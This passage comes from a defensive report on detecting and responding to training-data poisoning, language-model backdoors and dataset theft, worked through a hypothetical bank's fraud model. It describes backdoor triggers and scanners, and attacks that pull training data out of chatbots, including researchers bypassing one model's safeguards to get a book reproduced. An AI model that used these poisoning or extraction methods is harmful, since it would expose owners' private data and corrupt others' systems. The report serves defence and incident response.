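A defender can instead try to find the trigger through trigger inversion, in which software searches for an input that makes the model misbehave. Reese and colleagues consider this arguably the most successful approach in their programme's competitions, but it takes a great deal of computing. They judge that traditional detection methods are infeasible for large language models because there are too many possible text inputs.

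Shortly after their report, Microsoft published *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), which describes research towards a practical scanner for models whose parameters are public. Language models tend to memorise some of their training examples, so the scanner tries to extract poisoned ones and looks for fragments that recur. This avoids trying every possible input and does not require knowing the trigger or the harmful behaviour in advance.

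According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, tests of a backdoor scanner covered models with up to 14 billion parameters. The scanner recovered a working trigger in most of the six models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code. It works best on fixed phrases and may miss a trigger that varies or depends on context.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a different backdoor, which was related to Harry Potter and triggered by an obsessive tone. Of 512 short texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have triggered it. The paper did not test the complete scanner, and a larger sample would probably contain more related texts. At the same rate, 10,000 texts would include about 20. But none of those might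 trigger the backdoor either, and an analyst would still have to pick them out from the rest.

Searching for triggers also cannot detect poisoning that has no trigger. It would not have found the false medical information in Alber and colleagues' experiment, or the gradual shift in what the Italian bank's model accepted.

### Comparison with a model trained on trusted data

If the bank has some records it trusts, it can train a second model on them and investigate the cases where the two models disagree. Nobody needs to know what the poison looks like to make this comparison. But it can only reveal differences on the inputs the bank tries, so the two models may agree on every test and still differ when a trigger appears.

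Trusted data is also hard to find. The bank's most reliable labels are those its investigators have confirmed, but these are mostly for flagged payments, so a model trained only on them would represent ordinary customers poorly. The bank could instead use an old model from before the suspected attack, but customers' habits will have changed since then. Either way, many of the disagreements would have innocent explanations.

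A related method compares the models' parameters without running them. Reese and colleagues report that this is fast and works best on smaller models, when the defender has a reference set of other models. In large models, the traces of a Trojan become too faint to stand out. Without a reference set, one of the most successful methods was to train "student" models to imitate the suspect model and look for differences between them and the original.

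The programme's detectors also tended to be closely fitted to the models their developers had tuned them on. Many still worked when the model design changed, but they were very sensitive to training settings, such as how many times a model had gone through its data. Organisations that buy a detector should therefore test it on models like their own before relying on its results.

### Attack or innocent fault?

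Most of these methods detect that something is unusual, but data can become unusual without an attacker. The most common cause is drift, a gradual change in the data a model receives. If the bank's customers start shopping at different times, or a new kind of merchant appears, the model may become less accurate.

The NSA and its partner agencies say that, as a rule of thumb, a gradual change is more likely to be drift and an abrupt, dramatic one is more likely to be an attack. This is a sensible guide to which alarms to investigate first, but it can be wrong about both kinds of change. The attack in the Italian simulation was gradual, and the agencies' own examples of drift include a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres, which would be abrupt but not malicious.

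Labelling mistakes are hard to distinguish from sabotage, because a wrong label looks the same whether the reviewer was careless, tired or bribed. The pattern of errors may help a little, since random mistakes should be spread across many customers, while a bribed reviewer would favour a few accounts. But honest mistakes can also cluster. For example, a new reviewer who has misunderstood one rule will get every case of that type wrong. Technical faults can look like poisoning too, as the badly configured filter in Grosse and colleagues' survey did.

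A backdoor can arise without an attacker. Models can learn false shortcuts from clean data, such as associating cows with grass, which Reese and colleagues call "natural Trojans". These often caused false alarms because they behave much like planted backdoors. Microsoft also warns that benign failures can produce backdoor-like behaviour. A natural Trojan still needs fixing, since an attacker who discovers it can exploit it, but it does not prove that anyone tampered with the data.

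False alarms also add up when an organisation tests often. If the bank checks its model after each weekly retraining with a test that wrongly raises an alarm 5% of the time, it can expect two or three false alarms a year. If a real attack happens once in ten years and the test is certain to catch it, the bank would have about 26 false alarms and one true one over that decade, so any single alarm would have less than a 4% chance of being an attack. To tell whether an alarm is real, investigators need evidence from outside the model, such as who changed the records and who gained from the errors.

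## Would an organisation notice that a dataset had been stolen, and what could it then do?

Many organisations would not notice that a dataset had been stolen, or would hear of the theft from somebody else. Unlike poisoning, theft does not change the models trained on the dataset, and the dataset itself stays in place with the same checksum. Apart from signs of a break-in, the only evidence is a record of who read the data, which may be incomplete or held by a supplier.

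### Why copying is quiet

Reading a whole training set is routine. The bank's retraining script copies every record once a week, so a thief using the script's account would add one copy to the 52 that the bank makes each year. Data scientists also take large extracts for experiments. Ami Luttwak, a co-founder of the cloud security company Wiz, told The Record that when many teams handle and share massive amounts of data, exposures become "increasingly hard to monitor and avoid".

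The stolen copy can also be small. A million payment records of about a kilobyte each come to about one gigabyte, which a connection of one gigabit per second can move in eight seconds. An archive of 38 terabytes would take three and a half days over the same connection. An alarm on the volume of outgoing data therefore works better for image collections than for payment tables, though the tables may be more sensitive.

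When a supplier holds the data, its owner may be unable to see a theft. In October 2026, an intruder used an employee's credentials at Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, to take data belonging to several customers, including Uber. Arghire (2026) reports in *Uber Data Breach Impacts 150,000 People* that the stolen data included drivers' names, addresses and licence numbers. Fireworks found the misuse on 6 October, and Uber learned of it on 9 October, according to Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers' personal information*. According to David (2026) in *Fireworks AI Breach*, Uber had built the cloud environment in which the intruder read the records, but the credentials were valid and Uber's alerts never fired.

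An owner whose data sits entirely on a supplier's machines would have no alerts of its own to warn of a theft. It depends on the supplier to notice the theft, work out whose data was taken and tell the right customer. Firms that gather data carry the same risk. In November 2026, the web-scraping company Apify confirmed that an intruder had entered customer accounts and obtained personal information or stored data (Kovacs, 2026, *Apify Confirms Customer Data Accessed in Cyberattack*).

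### Nearly three years of open storage at Microsoft

Microsoft's accidental exposure of research storage, disclosed in September 2023, is unusually well documented because both Microsoft and the finder published accounts. Microsoft's AI research division offered models for recognising images in a public repository on the code-sharing site GitHub. Users downloaded the models through a link to Microsoft's cloud storage.

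The link contained a shared access signature (SAS) token, which gives anyone who has the link access to the storage. The person who creates a token chooses which files it covers, what the holder may do with them and when it expires. This token covered the entire storage account and let the holder overwrite and delete files as well as read them.

The account held 38 terabytes of private data, according to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*. The data included backups of two employees' workstations, which contained passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages from 359 employees. Microsoft (2023) describes the two as former employees and says the link exposed no customer data.

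Microsoft had at least two chances to catch the mistake. The link first appeared on GitHub on 20 July 2020 and was due to expire on 5 October 2021. On 6 October 2021, someone extended it to 2051, apparently without checking what it opened. Microsoft's scanner for leaked credentials also flagged the link, but Microsoft wrongly marked the finding as a false positive.

Wiz found the link while scanning the internet for misconfigured storage and reported it on 22 June 2023. Microsoft cancelled the link two days later, 1,069 days after it first appeared. The investigation of possible harm ended on 16 August, and the incident was disclosed on 18 September.

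Microsoft concluded that customers had faced no risk but did not say whether anyone besides Wiz had used the link, and it may have been unable to find out. Its cloud service, Azure, logs the use of such links only if the owner has turned on logging for that storage account, which costs extra. Azure's default usage statistics go back at most 93 days, about 9% of the period. Azure also keeps no record of a token being created, and the account would still have looked private to an administrator.

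This was an exposure with no known theft, and the private files that Wiz describes were staff backups rather than training data. Wiz sells tools that find such links, but Microsoft confirms the main facts. The case is still a fair test of detection, because a thief could have used the link for nearly three years.

Microsoft recommends links that last an hour or less, which works for two programs exchanging files but works poorly for a public download page. Wiz recommends keeping shared data in a separate storage account. That fits this case better, because even a badly configured link would then have exposed only files meant for the public.

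### Extraction through a model's answers

Someone who extracts training data by querying a model never opens the dataset, so the storage logs don't record the theft. If the owner runs the model, its query logs may hold evidence. If the owner has published the parameters, the attacker can run the model privately, and the owner will have no logs of those queries.

In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It sometimes stopped repeating the word and produced text from its training data instead. With $200 worth of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages.

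In a more recent study, *Extracting books from production language models* (January 2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues gave commercial models the opening of a book and had them continue it. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word, and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 95.8% in one test after the researchers bypassed its safeguards, while GPT-4.1 stopped at about 4%.

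These results are close to a worst case, because famous books occur many times on the web. In 2025, Cooper and colleagues found that the open model Llama 3.1 70B memorised a few famous books almost entirely, but even the largest models they tested did not memorise most books. A model is less likely to reproduce a customer's letter that occurs once in the bank's fine-tuning data, though repeated training on a small dataset raises the chance.

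The researchers could also check each answer against the real book. A thief who got a plausible customer record from the model would often be unable to tell whether it was real.

### Logs, limits and query monitoring

Access logs show which account read which files and when. They help only if the organisation turned them on before the theft, keeps them long enough and compares them with the activity it expects. For training data, that comparison can be simple. If only one script should read the bank's full dataset, on Sunday nights and from one environment, any other full read is a reason to call the person responsible. This check would miss a thief who took over the script.

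Limits on outgoing data slow copying or block it. The bank could let its training environment connect only to a few named addresses, and could cap how much any account may download. A cap of 1% of the dataset a day would still let a patient thief copy all of it in 100 days. David recommends sending suppliers as little data as possible and restricting each key they hold to particular data and networks.

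The Coalition for Secure AI recommends recording how much text goes into and out of a model, because unusually heavy use can be a sign that someone is extracting data through its answers. But an attacker can spread the requests over many accounts. The logs also become a sensitive dataset. The Fireworks breach exposed material including chat transcripts from Notion's AI assistant and records of coding sessions from Cursor, a maker of programming tools.

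Monitoring sometimes works. Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, reports in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it detected an intrusion into its own systems in July, largely with the help of AI. The intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets. We can't tell from known cases how often monitoring succeeds, because they exclude thefts that nobody noticed.

### Sixty planted markers

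An owner can also plant marker records, invented entries that no honest person has a reason to use. At the bank, a marker could be a fictitious customer with a working email address and a card number the bank never issued. If a message reaches that address, or someone tries to charge that card, the bank has good reason to think its data has leaked.

Suppose the dataset holds 60 markers and a thief copies a random 5% of the records. Each marker has a 95% chance of being left behind, so the chance that the thief takes at least one is

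1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

If a bank plants 60 marker records in a dataset and a thief copies a random 5% of the records, the copy will contain three markers on average and has about a 95% chance of containing at least one. If the thief copied only 1% of the records, that chance would fall to 45%, and the bank would need about 300 markers to restore it to 95%. A real thief might take one month or one region instead of a random sample, so the bank should spread its markers across the dataset.

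Taking a marker does not alert anyone, however. The bank learns of the theft only if the thief, or a later buyer, uses the marker in a way that the bank can see. If *u* is the chance that a stolen marker surfaces, each of the 60 markers has a 0.05*u* chance of being both stolen and seen, and the bank's chance of learning of the theft is

1 − (1 − 0.05*u*)⁶⁰

| Chance that a stolen marker surfaces | Chance that the bank learns of the theft |
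|---|---|
| 100% | 95% |
| 50% | 78% |
| 10% | 26% |
| 1% | 3% |

Even these figures are optimistic, because they treat the markers as independent. All the stolen markers surface if the thief emails every stolen address, and none do if the thief trains a private model. With a 10% chance that all of them surface and a 90% chance that none do, the bank's chance of learning of the theft drops from 26% to about 9.5%.

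Markers can also identify the source of a leak. If the bank puts different fictitious customers in the copies it gives its labelling firm and its cloud supplier, the marker that surfaces shows which copy leaked. The bank must keep a list of its markers separately from the dataset so that it can recognise them and leave them out of its own training.

### Was another model trained on the stolen data?

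Suppose a rival releases a language model whose output seems suspiciously close to the bank's letters. The bank could try membership inference on one letter at a time, but this rarely works for large language models. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan and colleagues found that such attacks did barely better than guessing in most settings. One reason is that these models are trained on enormous datasets, with only one or a few passes through the data.

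Many letters together give a stronger signal. The bank can compare the model's average error on *n* stolen letters with its average error on *n* similar letters that the thief never had. If the true difference is *d* standard deviations, the expected result in standard errors is

*z* = *d* × √(*n*/2)

If the difference *d* were 0.02, comparing 200 letters of each kind would give *z* = 0.2, which could easily be chance. Comparing 20,000 of each would give *z* = 2, and a model not trained on the stolen data would score that high only about 2% of the time. Maini and colleagues tested a more elaborate method of this type in *LLM Dataset Inference*, also from 2024. It distinguished training data from unseen data in parts of the Pile at a significance level of 0.1, with no false positives. That is encouraging, but this significance level allows a false positive rate of 10%, and the trials were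 too limited to establish that the true rate is low.

The comparison is fair only if the two groups of letters are alike. If the unseen letters are newer, they may mention new products, which would be harder for any model to predict. An innocent rival would then fail the test, and adding letters would make the wrong result look more certain. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, another paper from 2024, Zhang and colleagues argued more broadly that the owner usually has no sound way to measure how often the test flags models that were not trained on the data.

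Planted markers avoid this problem if the owner chooses them at random. The bank could invent 1,000 reference codes in the same format, pick one at random to put in the dataset, and keep the other 999 out of use. Because the choice is random, a model that was not trained on the dataset has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving the planted code the lowest error. Zhang and colleagues regard this kind of test as sound, along with getting the model to reproduce long passages of the private data.

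Testing a model for a planted code can miss a real theft, because a model trained on the code may not memorise it. Repeating the code in many records makes memorisation more likely, but also makes the code easier for a thief to find and delete. No general figure exists for how often the test misses a theft, because that depends on the model and on how many times the code occurs.

Comparing errors also requires the probabilities that a model assigns to text, which many commercial services do not reveal. A criminal who trains a private copy of the bank's fraud model will not let the bank test it. If the bank does test rivals, it should count how many it tests, because more tests will produce more false accusations, as with false alarms about poisoning.

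### The response, in order

The Coalition for Secure AI publishes six sample playbooks, none of them for dataset theft. The closest one covers intruders who trick a server into giving up cloud credentials, which could be the first stage of a dataset theft. Most of the response is routine security work, but several steps are specific to training data.

The bank should first close the access. Uber immediately cut its data connections with Fireworks after the company reported the intrusion. Closing access can also disrupt legitimate users. To cancel a single token of the kind Microsoft had published, the owner must replace the key that signed it, which also disables every other link signed with that key. A bank that has never tried this may hesitate when it needs to act quickly.

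The next step, taken at almost the same time, is to preserve the logs, because some records expire within weeks. The coalition recommends taking forensic copies before containment, which matters most when containment means wiping or rebuilding a machine. The bank should also ask its suppliers in writing to keep their logs.

Investigators then need to work out which version of the data the thief took. The bank's dataset changes every week, so they would compare the dates of the intrusion with a provenance record, which shows where each piece of data came from, who changed it and which models were trained on it. Sometimes the owner can examine the affected data directly. After a breach at Mixpanel, an analytics supplier, OpenAI obtained and reviewed the affected datasets, although they contained no training data.

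An organisation's first account of what was taken is often wrong or incomplete. Fireworks at first reported no evidence that anyone had reached customers' datasets. TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* reports that the company later found the intruder had affected datasets and unfinished models in a limited set of accounts. A second intrusion on 24 October, described in Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026), may explain part of the change.

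The investigation into a data breach at Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for AI companies, took about three months. In March 2026, criminals published infected versions of LiteLLM, an open-source tool that Mercor used. Those versions were online for about 40 minutes, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*. Mercor states in its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) that an intruder had access to its systems from 24 to 30 March and downloaded data.

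In early April, Nolan (2026) reported unconfirmed claims that the breach at Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI, had compromised datasets used by its customers. Mercor (2026) announced its findings on 25 June and described the effect on customer information as "very limited", because many customers work on their own platforms. It gave each customer the findings that concerned it but did not publish them, so outsiders cannot tell which training data, if any, the thieves obtained.

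The bank should cancel any passwords and keys that the stolen files might contain as soon as it knows that someone has copied the files, without waiting for such an investigation to end. Credentials end up in training data by accident because people paste them into code, messages and prompts. The Stack reported that Wiz found credentials for several services, including Git, Docker and Slack, in a small part of Microsoft's exposed storage. At Cursor, a key issued to Fireworks gave access to stored coding sessions, and credentials in those sessions led to a tampered extension in Cursor's marketplace cache.

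The bank must also judge what the thief can learn about its models. The stolen labels would show which past frauds the bank had recorded as legitimate, and so which kinds of fraud its model tends to miss. The records would also give the thief the real transactions that the attacker in the Italian simulation needed to train a stand-in model. The bank could respond by changing some of its model's inputs and having staff review more of the payments that the model narrowly approves. For Mercor's customers, the greater worry was that stolen material might reveal how they train their models, as The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) explains.

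The law may give an organisation a short deadline to notify the people affected, so it often has to start before it has all the facts. Mercor emailed its experts in early April and sent detailed notices in late June, once it knew what the intruder had downloaded. The organisation should also tell any business partners whose data was in the dataset.

Legal claims are the last step, though lawyers need to be involved from the start. An unknown thief is hard to sue, so the owner's most practical claim is usually against a supplier that broke its contract. That claim will be stronger if the contract required prompt notice, access to logs and deletion of old data. A trade-secret claim generally requires the owner to show that it took reasonable steps to keep the data secret, which would be difficult if it had left the data accessible through a public link for three years.

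The owner may also be sued. Mercor faced at least seven class actions by late April 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026), and disputes the claims. Customers can also leave. Meta paused its work with Mercor, and Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, reported in July that Mercor had lost Meta's business because of the breach. Mercor had announced two weeks earlier that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it. Both statements can be true if Mercor does not count Meta as a frontier lab.

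### A copy that nobody can recall

No step in this response gets the data back. A digital copy is as good as the original, can be duplicated in seconds and leaves no sign of how many duplicates exist. A supplier can certify that it has deleted a dataset, and an auditor can check the supplier's systems, but a thief's promise to delete one gives very little assurance, even with a recording of the deletion.

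The owner can only make the copy less useful. The bank can replace card numbers and passwords, and its fraud patterns will gradually go out of date. Some data keeps its value for much longer. The lawsuits against Mercor allege that the breach exposed contractors' facial biometric data, which cannot be replaced.

The bank must also check whether the intruder altered the data, because someone who can read data can often change it too. Microsoft's link would have let an attacker replace the shared models with files that ran malicious code when researchers opened them. Hugging Face looked for such changes after an intrusion into its systems and found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets.

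The bank can make this check by comparing its files with checksums stored where the intruder could not change them. If the files don't match the checksums and there is no innocent explanation, the bank has to deal with suspected poisoning as well as theft. Without stored checksums, it would need a backup from before the intruder first had access. For the files that Microsoft exposed, that would be a backup made before 20 July 2020.

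## What would a response plan for poisoned data contain?

A plan for poisoned data should help an organisation find out when the data entered its systems, which models were trained on it, and what clean data is left to rebuild from. Two published guides cover parts of this. The Coalition for Secure AI's framework is more detailed on roles and stages, while the *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free advice on software security, is more useful on evidence and suppliers. Both mainly address language models, so the bank in the earlier example would have to adapt them to its fraud model.

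### Types of incident

The coalition sorts incidents into five domains. Data incidents include poisoning, data leakage and tampering with a system's inputs. Model incidents include backdoors, model theft and inputs that fool a model. The other three are deployment (for example, prompt injection), infrastructure (for example, a break-in to the servers) and user interaction (for example, people using AI to write malware). A shorter list in the framework's summary also includes model drift, which is classed as a performance failure.

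These categories are more useful for filing a report afterwards than for responding in the first hour. They put poisoning and backdoors in different domains, although attackers often plant backdoors by poisoning data. A responder at the bank would at first know only that the model was making strange errors, which could come from poisoning, a backdoor or drift. The bank's plan should therefore start from the symptom and classify the incident later.

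OWASP's definition suits this approach because it covers any event where an AI system's behaviour leads to harmful or unintended outcomes, with or without an attacker. Most such events probably have no attacker. In *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026), Brennen, of the investment firm In-Q-Tel, reports that 95% of 169 AI incidents from 1988 to 2021 were unintentional. The count covers only incidents that reached the news, so it omits any poisoning that nobody noticed. The figure is still a good reason to check for a broken data feed before blaming an attacker.

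### Roles

The coalition offers this sample allocation of roles, which it expects organisations to adapt:

| Task | Does the work | Accountable | Consulted | Kept informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare an incident | AI engineer | Incident commander | – | Lawyers, communications staff |
| Investigate | AI engineer | AI engineer | Incident commander | Lawyers, communications staff |
| Take the model offline | AI engineer | Incident commander | Lawyers | Communications staff |
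| Communicate with outsiders | Communications staff | Lawyers | Incident commander | AI engineer |
| Write the review | AI engineer | Incident commander | Lawyers, communications staff | – |

For poisoning, the table relies too heavily on the engineer. The engineer may have built the pipeline that let in the poisoned data, and would then investigate it and write the review. The bank should have someone else check the findings. It should also add to the table the head of fraud operations, who knows what happens to payments when the model is off, and whoever manages the labels. The table also leaves out pausing the weekly retraining and approving the replacement model.

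OWASP gives a "model governance lead" the decision to roll back or switch off a model, while the coalition makes the incident commander accountable for it. Either can work, but a bank that borrows from both guides might end up with two people who each expect the other to decide. The plan should name one person, and a deputy for nights and weekends, and state when they may act without asking anyone else.

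OWASP also adjusts the team to the size of the organisation. For a company with fewer than 200 employees, it suggests five to seven people, most of them with other jobs. For a company with 200 to 2,000 employees, it suggests eight to fifteen, with machine-learning staff taking weekly turns on call.

### The coalition's poisoning playbook

The coalition's sample playbook for poisoned training data is written in CACAO, a standard format that security software can read. It has four steps:

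1. The workflow starts.
2. Software scans the training data for odd labels or shifts in the distribution. A record that scores above 0.85 counts as anomalous.
3. A person reviews the scores, compares them with known poisoning patterns such as backdoor signatures, and judges how likely poisoning is.
4. The workflow ends.

The workflow ends the same way whether the reviewer confirms poisoning or rules it out. Nobody receives an alert, pauses the retraining or takes the model offline. The playbook names the file that should run the scan but includes neither its code nor a reason for the 0.85 threshold. The bank would have to write the scan and set the threshold using its own data, and it would face the detection difficulties described earlier.

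This is incomplete by the Coalition for Secure AI's own standard, because under its framework a playbook should also cover containment, recovery and communication. The coalition's *Defending AI Systems*, a web page promoting the framework, wrongly states that every playbook in the library includes containment and recovery steps. The playbook for poisoned retrieval systems is a better model. After a suspicious finding, staff remove the item from the search index, alert its reviewers, clean it, rebuild the index and log the incident.

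The poisoning playbook therefore gives an organisation a way to look for poisoned data, but the organisation must write the rest of the response plan itself. It can take much of the material from the framework's general sections and OWASP's guide.

### What must exist before the alarm

The plan first needs an inventory of models. The coalition recommends listing every model in use with its owner, data, risks and importance to the business. OWASP also recommends listing the training datasets and each model file's checksum and storage location. The bank should list every model that learns from its payment records, including any that set card limits or choose which customers to call.

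The inventory shows which dataset a model used, but investigators also need the history of individual records. For each payment, the bank's provenance record should show where the data came from, when it arrived, who labelled it and when, and which version of the fraud model scored it. The model version is easy to forget, but investigators will need it if the model's decisions have affected later labels.

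An intruder who can edit this history can hide the poisoning, so the bank should sign the history or store it where ordinary accounts cannot change it. OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) announced a companion paper on tamper-proof records for machine learning.

The bank also needs old versions of the model, the dataset, and the code and settings that produced each model. Without the old code, engineers who rebuild a model may not be able to tell whether a difference comes from the cleaned data or from a software update.

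Trusted test data should be separate from the weekly pipeline, so that a bribed reviewer cannot corrupt both. A safer test set would be a few thousand payments whose labels two investigators have confirmed independently, provided that nobody who works on the training data can change them. The bank would need to add new cases regularly, because fraud changes.

Finally, the bank needs a fallback, since it cannot stop approving card payments while it investigates. This might be a short list of rules, such as blocking large payments from unfamiliar countries, with staff reviewing doubtful cases. The fallback will block more honest customers than the model does, so the bank should test it at normal volumes and know how many extra reviewers it needs.

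Robert Saul, who runs the team that helps Amazon's cloud customers with security incidents, gives similar advice in *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* (Saul, 2025). He reports that the teams that responded fastest had prepared their monitoring and containment decisions in advance. This is a supplier's account of its own customers, and he gives no figures in his summary, but the advice takes few resources to follow.

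### From the alarm to containment

The first sign at the bank might be a cluster of disputed payments. OWASP's signs include a change in the model's behaviour after retraining on new data, errors that consistently favour one party, and training data from an unverified source. Any of these should prompt the analyst on duty to call the engineer, even if the model's overall accuracy looks normal.

The engineer should first pause the weekly retraining and any automatic deletion of old model versions. Retraining again would produce another suspect model, and the deletion could remove the last clean one. Neither the coalition's framework nor OWASP's section on attacks on AI systems lists pausing retraining as a containment step, perhaps because both focus on language models, which few organisations retrain every week.

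Pausing retraining does the bank very little harm, because the model becomes only slightly out of date and the engineer can restart it if the alarm proves false. The bank can therefore let the engineer on duty pause retraining on suspicion alone, while only the named person may take the model offline.

The coalition recommends making forensic copies before containment, and these should include the model's parameters. For poisoning, OWASP adds the training data and, if the model learns continuously, a snapshot of its current state. The bank should also save the label history, training logs, code, settings and recent scores. If copying all of this would take hours, the team should save at least whatever the next step would overwrite, then begin containment without waiting for the rest.

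The named person then decides whether to use the fallback. OWASP advises checking what depends on the model and keeping containment proportionate to the effect on the business. Suppose the suspect model misses €10,000 more fraud a day than usual, all at one chain of shops, while the fallback rules would miss an extra €30,000 a day across all payments. The bank would do better to keep the model running and send every payment at that chain to a human reviewer. If investigators could not tell which payments were affected, the fallback would be the safer choice.

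### Tracing the suspect data

Investigators need to trace the poisoned data back to its source and forward to everything it has affected. To find the source, they take the payments the model misclassified, look for the training records that caused the errors, and check who created or labelled those records. The earliest suspect record gives only a provisional date of entry, since an attacker may have tested the route earlier with a few records that nobody has found.

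To find the effects, they use the inventory to list every dataset version that contained the suspect records and every model trained on those versions. The list should also include models fine-tuned from an affected model or trained on its outputs. The bank also has to check any decisions that other systems made using the fraud model's scores.

At the bank, the poisoning can also spread through the labels. If the poisoned model approves a fraudulent payment and nobody disputes it, that payment enters the next training set labelled as legitimate. Removing the attacker's original records would leave these mislabelled payments in place. Investigators can use the provenance record to pull out every payment that a suspect version of the model approved and that resembles the attack.

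### Restoring, retraining or forgetting

Restoring a version of the model from before the poisoning is the fastest repair, if one still exists, but that version will not detect newer kinds of fraud. Retraining from scratch on clean data takes longer but produces an up-to-date model. A third option, machine unlearning, is meant to make the existing model behave as if it had never been trained on the poisoned records. It appeals most to organisations whose models are too expensive to retrain.

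*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods on an image classifier and on GPT-2, a small language model fine-tuned on film reviews. The researchers poisoned between 1.5% and 2.5% of the training data. They gave each method a complete list of the poisoned samples, which a real defender would rarely have, and up to 10% of the computing used for the original training. No method matched retraining across all the attacks.

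Some methods worked against some attacks. In one test, 1,250 poisoned images among 50,000 cut the classifier's accuracy to 69.6%, and retraining without them gave 89.2%. Continuing to train the poisoned model on clean images brought accuracy back to 86.7%. Another method, which rebuilt only the model's last layers, left accuracy at 43.3%, well below the poisoned model's 69.6%.

However, continued training typically failed against targeted poisoning, even though the model's general accuracy stayed competitive. A bank that used this method and checked only overall accuracy could put a model back into service that still makes the errors the attacker chose.

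Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failures. Poisoned samples move a model's parameters further than ordinary samples do, so a small amount of computation may not be enough to move them back. The shift is also in a direction that clean data hardly affects, which would explain why more training on clean data does not reverse it. The researchers supported both ideas with experiments on simpler models, so the explanation is less certain for large ones.

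They also found that a common check on unlearning can be misleading. Most of the methods did well on a standard membership inference test, but a more sensitive test showed that the repaired model still responded to random noise the researchers had added to some training samples. They had kept a copy of the noise so they could measure this response. A supplier's claim that its model has passed a membership inference test is therefore weak evidence that the poison is gone.

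Other studies report mixed results. *Learn to Unlearn for Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reported that its method recovered much of the accuracy lost to flipped labels, even when up to half of the samples were poisoned. When *MUBox* (2025) tested that method on a different image model, it could not maintain accuracy once the number of poisoned samples rose from 2,500 to 5,000. *MUBox* also found that how well unlearning worked varied considerably with the type and setting of the attack. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) found that unlearning left traces even without poisoning, as unlearned models recognised slightly altered copies of "forgotten" samples more often than retrained models did.

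Retraining removes only the poison that investigators have found. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, researchers manipulated 1% of the training data and showed that identifying 80% of the manipulated samples was not enough, even with retraining from scratch. One unlearning method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, removed a simple backdoor when only 10% of the poisoned samples were known. However, it was also among the eight methods that Pawelczyk and colleagues tested, so it is not a general solution.

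*Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) improved the method for cases where the defender has identified only some of the poison, and reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. An organisation that cannot afford to retrain could use this as a temporary measure, with extra monitoring. The bank already retrains every week, so it would gain little from unlearning. Its main difficulty is deciding which records to leave out, and the 80% result suggests that it should exclude everything from the suspect route, including records that look normal.

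### A poisoning nine weeks old

Suppose the bank traces the strange approvals to one account at an outside firm that reviews disputes. The first false label is nine weeks old. The bank has retrained nine times since then and keeps each version for four weeks, so every version it still has is suspect. The bank trained its last clean model between nine and ten weeks before the alarm and deleted it more than five weeks before the investigation began.

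The bank must use its fallback and rebuild the training set from provenance records. Suppose the set holds a million payments from the past year. The records show that the suspect account set 1,800 labels in nine weeks, and that the suspect models approved another 6,000 payments resembling the attack. Excluding all 7,800 would remove less than 1% of the data. Staff could also recheck the 1,800 labels and restore the payments that were labelled correctly, which would take 150 hours at five minutes per label.

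Without provenance records, the bank would know roughly when the trouble began but not which labels to distrust. The cautious choice would be to discard all nine weeks of data, about 173,000 payments (9/52 of a million), including the bank's only examples of the newest frauds. If the reviewer had also changed labels on older payments, those labels would remain in the data, because the bank would have no record of the changes.

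The example leads to a general rule about how long to keep versions. Let *D* be the time from the poison's entry to the alarm, *h* the time from the alarm until someone stops automatic deletion, and *w* the interval between versions. The last clean version dates from at most *w* before the poison entered, so when deletion stops it is at most *D* + *h* + *w* old. To be sure that it still exists, the organisation must keep versions for a period *K* such that

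*K* ≥ *D* + *h* + *w*

With *D* at nine weeks and *w* at one week, the bank would have needed to keep versions for ten weeks, assuming it stopped deleting them at once. It kept them for four weeks, which would protect it only against poisoning that it noticed within three weeks.

Nobody knows *D* in advance, and no reliable figures exist for how long poisoning usually goes unnoticed, so the bank should choose a cautious value. In the Italian simulation, an attacker with complete knowledge stayed undetected for the full two months. Customers may also take months to dispute a payment, and until they do, the bank may have no evidence that a label is wrong. Keeping versions for a year would be more sensible than keeping them for ten weeks.

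Two years of weekly versions, at about one gigabyte each, would take up 104 gigabytes, which is cheap to store. An organisation with larger datasets could keep every version for 13 weeks and then one in four up to two years, leaving about 36 versions instead of 104. However, *w* would rise to four weeks for the older versions, so the last clean one might be up to four weeks older than necessary.

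A bigger drawback is that each old dataset gives thieves another copy of customers' records to steal, and privacy law may limit how long the bank can keep it. The bank could store one full copy and a log of changes, and use them to reconstruct earlier versions. It should keep the old versions where the accounts that run the weekly retraining cannot alter them. Otherwise, an intruder using those accounts could poison the backups too.

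### Tests before release

The coalition recommends trying to reproduce the attack on the repaired system. The bank should collect frauds of the kind that the poisoned model approved, keep them out of the new training set, and see whether the replacement catches them. If it catches all of *n* such frauds, the bank can be 95% confident that its true miss rate for them is below

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

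If there are no misses in 300 test frauds, the upper limit on the miss rate is about 1%. With only 30 test frauds, it is about 10%, which may be too high for a known attack. The calculation assumes that the test frauds are typical of those the attacker would try next, and it doesn't cover a second backdoor with a different trigger.

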